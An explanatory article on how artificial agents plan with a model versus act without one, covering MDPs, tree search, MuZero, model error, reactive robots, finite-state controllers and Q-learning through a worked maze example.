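# Planning with a model and acting without one in artificial agents

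## What models, plans and policies are

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, such as a chessboard, a warehouse floor or a folder of computer files, and chooses actions that change them. It can choose in two broad ways. It can use a model of its environment to predict where different actions would lead before choosing one, as a route-finding program does when it compares several roads on a map. Or it can go straight from what it observes to an action without making a prediction, like a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever its bumper touches a wall.

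Researchers usually call the first kind of agent model-based and the second model-free. Planning needs a usable model and takes time at every decision. An agent without a model can act almost instantly, though often only after long training on similar problems. Patsantzis (2025) argues in *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* that an agent working alone in unfamiliar surroundings has to combine the two approaches. Judging that claim requires care with terms, because "model-free" has at least two meanings in the literature, and "planning", "controller" and "world model" are nearly as ambiguous.

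### The loop between agent and environment

Most of the theory starts from a loop that repeats at each time step. The agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which may mean accepting a poor reward now. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on agents that learn by trial and error, treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the calculation of the reward, even if the agent knows exactly how that calculation works.

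The state of the environment is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. An observation is what the agent's sensors report, which may be much less than the full state. A chess program observes the whole board, which is nearly the full state, but a delivery robot sees only one stretch of corridor and has to remember or infer the rest. The transition function, written P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that state s' comes next if the agent takes action a in state s.

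This notation assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, a condition called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a restriction on how the state is described, not on the environment itself. If a door is open because somebody unlocked it ten minutes ago, the state has to include "door unlocked" but can leave out the ten minutes of history.

Together these parts make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, which textbooks write as a tuple (States, Actions, P, R, γ):

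- States: the set of states the environment can be in.
- Actions: the set of actions open to the agent.
- P: the transition function.
- R: the reward function, which gives the expected reward for an action in a state.
- γ (gamma): the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the worth of a reward once for every step of delay.

When an agent cannot see the whole state, the tuple also includes a set of possible observations and a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. This extended tuple is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

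### A maze with one exit

A maze of eight cells can illustrate these ideas. The agent starts at S. A corridor runs up through C1 and C2 to a junction, J, where a left arm (L1, L2) and a right arm (R1, R2) branch off. The exit is at L2, and the right arm is a dead end.

```
[L2] [L1] [J ] [R1] [R2]
exit      [C2]
          [C1]
          [S ]
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the run ends when the agent reaches L2, so it collects the most reward by getting there in the fewest moves. The shortest route takes five moves: up, up, up, left, left.

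The choice of −1 per move matters because it gives shorter routes a higher total reward. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and that never gets any better at escaping. A run of five moves earns the same total as a run of five hundred, so the robot has no incentive to escape sooner.

As an MDP, the maze has eight states, one per cell. Its transition function includes entries such as P(L1|J,left) = 1 and P(S|S,left) = 1, where the agent bumps into a wall and stays in S. The maze is deterministic because every transition probability is 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery, P(C1|S,up) might be 0.9 and P(S|S,up) 0.1.

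In the easy version, the agent's sensors report the name of its cell, so observation and state are the same. In the harder version, they report only which of the four neighbouring cells are open, so C1 and C2 look identical, each with an opening above and below. L1 and R1 also look identical, although an agent at L1 should keep going left, while an agent at R1 that moves left is heading back to the junction.

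### Policies and values

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can face. The best policy for the maze is to go up in S, C1 and C2 and left everywhere else. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a wider definition in which the policy's input is the agent's whole history of observations and actions, together with its current task. The history is useful even when the agent can see the full state, because in an unfamiliar environment the results of earlier actions are evidence about how the environment works.

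An agent that plans also has a policy. Sutton and Barto allow a policy to be anything from a lookup table to an extensive search that the agent carries out before each move. The table and the search may even pick the same action in every cell of the maze, though they compute it differently.

The value function measures how good a state is in the long run. Under a policy π, the value of state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

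v_π(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards that follow when the agent starts in s and keeps to π. In the maze γ can be 1, since a sensible run always ends. The values under the best policy are then simply the number of moves left, with a minus sign: 0 at L2, −1 at L1, −2 at J, −3 at C2, −4 at C1 and −5 at S. In the right arm they are −3 at R1 and −4 at R2. An agent that walked to R2 and stayed there would collect −1 for ever, and the sum would have no finite value. This is one reason for discounting: with γ = 0.9 the same endless penalty adds up to −10.

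The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, and the Bellman equation states the relation exactly:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [ r + γ v_π(s') ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and r is the reward on the way to s'. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at J to decide between left and right, and turns back whenever it finds itself at R1. From L1 the exit is one move away, so v(L1) = −1. From R1 the agent spends one move getting back to the junction, so v(R1) = −1 + v(J). The equation for J becomes

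v(J) = ½(−1 − 1) + ½(−1 − 1 + v(J))

which gives v(J) = −4. The best policy achieves −2, so tossing the coin costs two extra moves on average.

A value can also be attached to an action in a state, instead of to the state alone. If the agent behaves perfectly afterwards, going left at J is worth −2 and going right is worth −4. An agent that has stored those two numbers can compare them and go left without knowing where that leads. An agent that has stored only the state values, −1 for L1 and −3 for R1, can't use them to choose until it also knows which action leads to which cell. That knowledge is a small model, and Sutton and Barto describe using it to compare the two cells as the simplest, almost degenerate, case of planning.

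### Four ways to draw the line

Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. A model doesn't have to contain the transition probabilities. For example, a program that simulates rolling twelve dice and adds them up is a model of their total. Sutton and Barto call this a sample model. It is much easier to write than a distribution model, which would list every possible total with its probability. They define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy.

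That definition covers two different activities. In decision-time planning, the agent works out what to do when it reaches a state, acts, and plans again at the next state. In background planning, it uses the model between decisions to improve a stored policy or value function, which it later uses to choose actions immediately. An agent could therefore do a lot of background planning without looking ahead at all when it acts.

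Geffner and Bonet, in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, work in a different tradition, which starts with a description of a problem and looks for a general program to solve it. They regard planning as the model-based approach to choosing actions. Its simplest form, classical planning, has a finite set of states, a known initial state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a deterministic transition function, and a positive cost for each action. It has no reward signal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. The lowest-cost plan in the maze is up, up, up, left, left, with a total cost of 5.

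A plan of this kind is weaker than a policy because the action at each step depends only on the step's number, not on what the agent sees. Engineers call such a plan open-loop. If the agent slips once in the corridor, its third "up" brings it to C2 instead of J, and it then walks into the left wall twice and stops. A policy for the same maze would still prescribe "up" at C2. Planning research moved past this limitation long ago, and Geffner and Bonet devote much of their book to planners whose output depends on observations. They call that output a "controller", a term they use for whatever prescribes the next action, whether a programmer wrote it, an agent learned it or a planner derived it from a model.

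Patsantzis uses "controller" for nearly the opposite, an agent that selects actions without a model and therefore without a plan. An agent that solves planning problems with a model is a "solver". Patsantzis's controllers are finite-state controllers, which are sets of rules of the form (q, o, a, q'). Each rule means that if the internal label is q and the observation is o, the agent takes action a and switches the label to q'. The rules don't represent the state of the environment or the effects of actions. Patsantzis also holds that a model-based agent must know the state of its environment. Geffner and Bonet would not accept this as part of the definition, since one of their first examples is a planner for a game in which the pits and the monster are hidden.

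"Solver" also has a related use in Geffner's (2018) *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, which contrasts solvers with learners. A solver accepts any problem of a given mathematical type and computes the answer from the problem's description, while a learner derives a general rule from data or experience. This contrast is about where the answer comes from and has little to do with what the sensors can detect.

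A fourth definition is based on memory use rather than behaviour. In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) wanted to prove a theorem about learning without a model, so they needed a sharp boundary. Their intuition was that model-based algorithms retain some information about transitions while model-free ones keep only values, but they found this hard to turn into a firm rule. Instead, they call a learning algorithm model-free if its memory always grows more slowly than n²m as the environment gets larger, where n²m is the number of entries in a full transition function for n states and m actions. For a maze with eight cells and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 256 entries, while a table of action values has 32, although the definition concerns growth and not any single maze.

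Strehl and colleagues admit that their definition is "somewhat unintuitive", and it gives odd results. In a deterministic environment, each state and action has just one successor, so a complete model fits into n × m entries, well under the limit. Dyna-Q, a program in Sutton and Barto's book, keeps such a table of remembered transitions and plans with it in the background. Sutton and Barto present it as a planning agent, but the memory definition, taken literally, makes it model-free. It would also be model-free in Patsantzis's usage, because it chooses actions only by looking up stored values.

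### Two questions inside "model-free"

Separating two questions resolves much of this disagreement. The first is whether the agent looks ahead with a model when it chooses an action at run time. The second is whether it acquired its policy or values with the help of a model or from real experience alone. Patsantzis's definition concerns the first question, while Strehl and colleagues address only the second. The answers are independent, so there are four combinations, and researchers have built systems of all four kinds.

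| | Learned with a model | Learned without a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks ahead when choosing** | AlphaZero (chess, Go): searches ahead in training and again during play | TD-Gammon (backgammon): learned the values of positions from games against itself, and searches a few moves ahead from them |
| **Does not look ahead when choosing** | Dyna-Q (small mazes and similar tasks): improves its action values on simulated moves, then looks them up | DQN (Atari video games): learned action values from play, then picks the highest |

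Some agents do not fit neatly into one cell. TD-Gammon belongs on the right because its learning rule needed only the sequence of positions that came up in play, but the program also used the rules of backgammon to compute which positions its own moves would produce. Sutton and Barto describe a similar program that learns tic-tac-toe, which can predict the board after each of its own moves but has no model of its opponent. So an agent can be model-based about one part of its environment and model-free about another.

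The table leaves out planners that don't learn. Geffner describes one, IW(1), that plays Atari games about as well as DQN without any training, but takes roughly half a second to compute each move. The table also doesn't show where a model comes from. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, while Dyna-Q learns its model from its own experience, and both count as learning with a model.

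Like Dyna-Q, Patsantzis's controller acts without a model but learned with the help of one, in its case from solutions that a model-based solver had produced. Calling it "model-free" is therefore accurate only about how it acts, and anyone arguing that such agents can do without models would need to specify whether they mean during learning or when acting. The term is best avoided on its own, since "model-free learning" and "acting without a model" are unambiguous. An agent that maps its observation, perhaps with a small memory, directly to an action is a reactive controller, regardless of how it acquired its rules.

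### What "world model" has come to mean

In the 2020s the phrase "world model" spread beyond this literature. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists predictors of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that produce future observations and actions together. Some researchers also count a policy as a world model, because acting well may require implicit knowledge of the world. Zhu defines the term broadly enough to cover most of these uses, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

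*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds world models, sorts them by what they output. Renderers output images for people to view, simulators output states with geometry and physics that other programs can compute on, and planners output actions. The essay traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and the term's technical sense to the loop between agent and environment. The taxonomy is helpful, but its "planner" is any system that turns an observation and a goal into an action. In reinforcement learning, such a system is called a policy, and it may involve no planning.

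The narrow sense of "model" is the useful one for comparing planning with reacting. In this sense, a model is the agent's own representation of the transition function, and of the reward or goal, which the agent can query for the effects of actions it has not yet taken. A one-step predictor that takes J and "left" and returns L1 qualifies. So does a simulator, if the agent can try out actions in it before choosing. A video generator may or may not qualify. One trained on recordings of agents that always turn left at the junction will predict quite accurately that L1 comes after J, but it will not help an agent find out what lies to the right. If a video generator accepts an action as input and its predictions remain accurate for actions that were rare in the recordings, the agent can plan with it, even if it returns only pictures.

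## How an agent plans with a model

An agent that plans at decision time goes through the same cycle whenever it has to act:

1. It takes its current state as the starting point.
2. It uses its model to predict which states its possible actions would lead to, and usually what could follow from those states.
3. It scores the predicted futures, for example by their total reward or by how close they come to a goal.
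4. It carries out the first action of the future with the best score.
5. It observes the result and plans again from there.

Replanning, the last step, lets the agent recover from surprises, such as a slip in the maze's corridor, that would make a fixed list of moves fail. The cycle assumes that the agent knows its current state. An agent whose sensors can't determine its state has to plan with a probability distribution over possible states, which is much harder.

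Planning methods differ mainly in which futures they examine and how they score them.

### Finding a route through the maze

Breadth-first search is a simple way to plan when the environment is deterministic and the agent has a goal state to reach. The search examines every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on, skipping any state it has already reached. From S, only "up" leads anywhere new, to C1. The search then reaches C2, then J, and then both L1 and R1, which are four moves from the start. It expands L1 by querying the model for the result of each action there, and finds that "left" leads to L2, the exit. Tracing the path back gives the plan up, up, up, left, left.

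The search expands five cells (S, C1, C2, J and L1) with four actions each, so it queries the model at most 20 times. The agent doesn't move until the search has finished. No shorter plan exists, because the search examines all shorter routes first. However, breadth-first search weights every move equally, and it requires each action to have one definite result, so it can't handle a slippery floor.

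### Computing the value of every cell

The Bellman equation can handle both unequal rewards and uncertain results. The version for planning replaces the average over a policy's actions with the best available action:

v\*(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [ r + γ v\*(s') ]

Here v\*(s) is the value of state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. In this example, the agent earns 1 for entering the exit and 0 for every other move, with γ = 0.9. The discount now makes shorter routes to the exit worth more, as the −1 per move did before.

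Value iteration solves the equation by brute force. It starts with a value of 0 for every cell, applies the equation to all of them, and repeats until nothing changes:

| Sweep | Values that change |
|---|---|
| 1 | L1 = 1 |
| 2 | J = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 3 | C2 = R1 = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 4 | C1 = R2 = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| 5 | S = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 |

The values spread backwards from the exit, one cell per sweep. The agent can then use its model to look one move ahead and pick the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted value of the next cell. At L1, "left" scores 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and "right" scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. L2 keeps its value of 0 because the run ends at the exit. Unlike the route that breadth-first search returned, the agent can use the values to choose an action in every cell, including R2.

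The same method works when actions have uncertain results. If the floor at S is slippery, so that "up" works only nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent at S, the equation for S becomes v(S) = 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × v(S)). This gives about 0.649, slightly less than before because the agent sometimes wastes a move.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Value iteration visits every state in every sweep, which is practical for eight cells but not for chess. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) starts from the current state and concentrates on the futures that look most promising. In the programs that made it famous, a neural network guides the search by estimating a policy and a value for each state.

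The search builds a tree of states through many short simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides each simulation into three stages. In selection, the search follows the tree down from the current state, picking one action at each state, until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. In expansion, the search adds that state, and the network computes a policy and value for it. In backup, the search passes the new value back up the path and updates the average value of every action along the way.

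The selection stage needs a rule that balances actions that have done well against actions the search has barely tried. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a simple version, in which the search picks the action a that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √max(1, N(s)) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value that simulations have found after taking a in s.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network's policy gives to a, called the prior.
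- N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, and N(s,a) the number of those that took a.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Braun uses 1.5.

Suppose the agent is at J and considers only left and right. The network has a bad prior, 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left, but its values are accurate, so simulations to the right return 0.729 and simulations to the left return 0.9. If Q starts at 0 for an untried action, the first 13 simulations go right. By then the score for right has fallen to 0.729 + 1.5 × 0.8 × √13/14 ≈ 1.04, while the score for left has risen to 1.5 × 0.2 × √13 ≈ 1.08. The 14th simulation goes left and returns 0.9, which raises the score for left to 1.46. After 1,000 simulations, about four in five have gone left. The agent favours the action with the most visits, so it goes left despite the network's prior.

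### Planning when actions are continuous

Tree search has to list the available actions, but a robot arm's motors accept any value within a range, and these values can't all be listed. Robots therefore often use model-predictive control (MPC). The planner looks for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, the robot carries out the first action or the first few, and the planner starts again from the new observation.

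The cross-entropy method is a common way to find the sequence. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study planners that use it with the following settings:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions from a probability distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the model and compute its cost, meaning how far the predicted final state is from an image of the goal.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and fit the distribution to them.
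4. Repeat until there have been 30 rounds, then return the average of the final distribution as the plan.

One plan thus takes 9,000 simulated sequences. Other planners make better use of fewer samples. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes a program called TD-MPC2 that draws some of its candidate sequences from a learned policy. It also adds a learned value for the last predicted state, so the score partly accounts for what happens after the horizon.

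### Given rules and learned models

AlphaZero plans with the rules of its game. Its search uses them in three places: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise when the game is over. Most environments come with no such rulebook. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero to plan without one, using three functions that it learns from experience:

- A representation function turns recent observations into an internal state.
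- A dynamics function takes an internal state and an action, and returns a reward and the next internal state.
- A prediction function takes an internal state and returns a policy and a value.

The search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, with the dynamics function in place of the rules. MuZero still gets the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it predicts during the search.

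MuZero's model predicts only reward, value and policy, not what the board or screen will look like, because the search needs nothing else from it. The search computes Q from the rewards and values, takes P from the policy, and counts visits itself. In a maze with patterned wallpaper, a model trained to predict camera images would use much of its capacity on the wallpaper, which MuZero's internal state can leave out. During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead along sequences it has actually played, and all three functions are adjusted together until those predictions match the rewards received and the improved policies and values that search produced.

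This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceed it in Go. MuZero also beat R2D2, then the best agent that learned without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari games. Later experiments suggest that it loses little by not learning to predict what its observations look like. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained a version that also had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much the same. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports no clear trend in playing strength either, in Go or in the Atari game Breakout.

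The saving is probably a disadvantage when the goal changes. If the exit moved from L2 to R2, a model that predicts the next cell would remain correct, and value iteration could immediately use it to compute new values. But MuZero's training does not require its internal states to preserve anything that did not help it reach the old exit.

### Too many futures

If every state offers b actions and the planner looks d steps ahead, there are b^d possible sequences. The maze has 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves, and only one ends at the exit. Breadth-first search avoided trying most of them because nearly all return to cells it had already seen. Skipping repeated states helps less when there are many states. A game with 30 legal moves per turn has about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves, while the largest budget in Braun's chess experiments was 100,000 simulations per move.

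Practical planners therefore use a policy to ignore most actions and estimates of value or distance to stop searching early, but both shortcuts can fail. Hamrick and colleagues took trained MuZero agents and replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which explores all actions equally. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent did substantially worse when it searched each of its five actions once than when it followed its policy without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the learned values were unreliable for actions the policy rarely took, which breadth-first search also considered.

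In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), a planner for simulated robot tasks often failed when the target was further away than it looked ahead. It looked five steps ahead and preferred actions that brought the scene closer to the target. With a perfect simulator as its model, it succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. Distance to the target was a poor measure of progress because a robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp anything.

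The same five-step planner, given a learned model and an image of the finished task as its target, succeeded in 23% of attempts when it saw only the first observation and in 30% when it replanned after every step. Looking thirty steps ahead raised this to 47% with the same amount of computation. Giving the five-step planner a series of targets five steps apart raised success the most, to 76%. However, those targets came from an expert's demonstration of the same task, and an agent working alone would have to find its own.

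### Errors that grow with the horizon

Looking further ahead brings a different problem. After the first step, a learned model makes each prediction from its own previous prediction, so it builds on any mistake it has already made. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how large the error can become after n steps:

error after n steps ≤ Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

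Δ is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting state. K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The bound uses the smaller of the model's K and the environment's.

Suppose a model is wrong by at most 1 cm per step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most K. If K = 1, the errors add up to at most 10 cm after ten steps. If K = 1.2, the limit is 26 cm after ten steps and 187 cm after twenty. If K = 0.8, the total can never exceed 5 cm, however long the prediction. A pole balanced on its end behaves like the K = 1.2 case, since a small difference in angle soon becomes a large one, while a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl is closer to K = 0.8.

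The formula gives a worst case, but experiments also point to the importance of the environment's behaviour. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the training method, and found that the system's dynamics mattered most.

Long plans can work even though a model's errors compound. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as a perfect one even in ten-second searches, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. In Atari games, MuZero's scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. Alrasheed and colleagues found their robot model still useful thirty steps ahead.

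### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

The bound assumes that the sequence of actions is fixed in advance, but a planner chooses the sequence with the best predicted result. If several plans are equally bad in reality, the planner will choose the one whose result the model overestimates most.

A single false entry in the maze model can trap the agent. Suppose the model has P(L2|C1,left) = 1, although a wall blocks that move. Every other prediction is correct, so the model would do well on almost any test of accuracy. But breadth-first search will return the plan "up, left" because it takes two moves instead of five. The agent bumps into the wall at C1, observes that it is still at C1, and plans "left" again. Replanning corrects the agent's estimate of its position but doesn't change the model, so the agent will stay at C1 until it also learns from the failed move.

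Tian and colleagues measured the same effect in published robot and navigation models. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The team carried out the planner's current plan after each round of the cross-entropy method. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling.

The problem came from the training data, in which the stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the video frames. The model therefore underestimated the effect of each action, and the planner chose actions that were too large. With corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

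The effect varied across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less. *Dream-MPC* (2026) likewise found only small differences between predicted and actual reward on a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept the errors small.

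Planners tend to find errors in the model because they try actions the training data doesn't cover. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) measured how a model's error grows as the agent's policy moves away from the policy that collected the data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes training the model further on the sequences the planner produces.

Tian and colleagues changed how plans are scored and kept the model the same. They trained a small network to infer which actions led from one predicted state to the next, and penalised plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%, but brought no significant gain for planners that rarely had the problem.

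### How much search adds

The best-known measurement of how much search helps comes from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, which DeepMind published in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports its ratings with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055, only slightly below AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

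Braun's chess program provides a more recent and more detailed measurement. Its network is small, with 6.3 million parameters, and trained for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Braun then played it against the chess engine Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search:

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
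| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each tenfold increase still helped, but less than the one before. These ratings can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's, because an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the opponents. For example, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes a chess network that looks no more than one move ahead and rates 2,895 against people in online blitz games but 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. At either rating, the network plays strong chess with almost no search.

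Both networks had learned partly by imitating the results of their own searches, so switching the search off at the end does not show how they would have done without planning. Hamrick and colleagues separated the effect of search during training from its effect in the final test by comparing versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go, Sokoban and simulated robots. They set a random policy at 0% and full MuZero at 100%, and took the median across tasks. A version that looked only one step ahead in training, and not at all afterwards, scored 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute what the policy should learn raised the score to 68.5%, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both raised the score to 90.3%. Search during the final test added the remaining 10 points or so, although it was crucial in Go and in a pendulum task. In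 most of these tasks, planning helped more in training the policy than in choosing moves during the final test.

Recent results from control tasks are mixed. Alrasheed and colleagues took a robot policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions, had it propose eight action sequences at each step, and used a learned model to pick one. With nearby targets from an expert's demonstration, success rose from 65% to 77% over sixteen tasks. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero because none of the proposed sequences was good. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested similar selection at 64 points in four tasks, with sixteen candidate plans per point. Choosing by learned value succeeded 51.6% of the time, against 50.2% for choosing at random. Always choosing the best plan would have reached only 59.4%, because at 51 of the 64 points the candidates either all succeeded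 or all failed.

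## How an agent acts without a model

An agent that acts without a model computes each action directly from an observation, without predicting and comparing futures as a planner does. It carries out the action, takes in a new observation and repeats. The rules for choosing sensible actions have to be found beforehand. An engineer can write them by hand, a planner can derive them from a model, or the agent can learn them by trial and error.

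### Layers of hand-built reactions

In the 1980s most mobile robots worked through a fixed sequence. They built a model from their sensor readings, planned with it and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dropped both the model and the plan. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes robots made of "independent and parallel activity producers", each of which connects the sensors to the motors on its own. The layers in *Intelligence Without Representation* include:

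- Avoid, which steers the robot away from anything too close.
- Wander, which picks a new heading every so often.
- Explore, which looks for distant places and heads towards them.

All the layers run all the time. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower layer keeps working, so a robot exploring an office still swerves when somebody steps in front of it.

A robot with only the first two layers could solve the maze. "Avoid" would keep it off the walls and "wander" would pick one of the open directions at random. It would take 33 moves on average to get from S to L2, compared with five for the shortest route. The average would also be 33 if the exit were at R2, because the robot's rules don't depend on where the exit is.

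Brooks's robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices, but longer tasks were harder. There is no record of Herbert, a robot built to collect drink cans, doing the whole job without a mistake. Higher layers also interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to one layer could force engineers to redesign the rest.

### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is easier to write down in full, as a set of tuples (q, o, a, q') that give the label, the observation, the action and the new label. Patsantzis writes an observation as four letters for the cells above, right, below and left, with p for passable and u for unpassable. At S only the cell above is open, so the observation is puuu. Four tuples are enough for the maze:

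| Tuple | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| (q0, puuu, up, q0) | S |
| (q0, pupu, up, q0) | C1 and C2 |
| (q0, uppp, left, q0) | J |
| (q0, upup, left, q0) | L1 and R1 |

A small program runs the controller from outside. It reads the sensors, looks up the matching tuple, sends the action to the motors and stores the new label. The agent reaches L2 in five moves and never needs a label other than q0. If it slips in the corridor, it sees the same observation again and repeats "up", so it recovers where a fixed list of moves would fail.

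Patsantzis gives an example of two mazes that differ only in the position of the exit, where a controller for one fails in the other. The same happens here if the exit is at R2. The agent walks to L2, observes upuu, finds no matching tuple and stops. Three more tuples fix this:

- (q0, upuu, right, q1) turns the agent round at L2.
- (q1, upup, right, q1) takes it right through L1, and later through R1.
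- (q1, uppp, right, q1) takes it straight across J.

The seven tuples solve both mazes, in five moves if the exit is on the left and nine if it is on the right. The label q1 records that the agent has already tried the left arm, which is why it can go left at J the first time and right the second. (Memory like this is also a common remedy for sensors that hide part of the state.)

The new controller can fail when a move doesn't succeed, because the label changes anyway. If the agent slips while turning round at L2, it will be at L2 with label q1, and no tuple covers that case. Earlier researchers had described finite-state controllers as compact, able to solve many problems at once, and robust to uncertainty, but Patsantzis found no evidence in the literature that they were robust.

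A controller of this kind always takes the same action for the same label and observation. Patsantzis instead allows several tuples to match, and the outside program tries the alternatives in turn. His controller for navigating grids has 128 of the 960 possible tuples.

### Learning from reward

Writing rules by hand requires someone who knows the solution. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, lets an agent find one from its own experience. The agent keeps a table with a value Q(s,a) for every state and action, and after each move it updates one entry:

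Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate of the action's value and the stored one. The new estimate is the reward the agent has just received, r, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s'. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate. The formula resembles the Bellman equation but has no transition probabilities, because the agent observes which state comes next.

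Suppose the agent can see which cell it is in, earns 1 for entering the exit and 0 for every other move, and starts with a table full of zeros. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, each update replaces the old entry completely. If the agent takes the direct route every time, one entry changes per run:

| Run | Entry that changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q(L1,left) | 1 |
| 2 | Q(J,left) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
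| 3 | Q(C2,up) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 4 | Q(C1,up) | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| 5 | Q(S,up) | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 |

During the first run, every update before the last one combines a reward of 0 with a next state worth 0, so no values change until the agent enters the exit. On the second run, the agent moves from J into L1, which now has a nonzero value, so J gets one too. S does not get one until the fifth run.

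Value iteration produced these same numbers in five sweeps without moving the agent, and it also found values for the right arm. The Q-learner has made 25 real moves and still has zeros for everything in R1 and R2. In practice its first run would be much longer, since an agent with a table full of zeros has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

A learning rate of 1 suits only a deterministic maze. On a slippery floor, it would make the value of "up" at S jump after every slip and every success, while a smaller rate would average over them. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the values instead, as in DQN.

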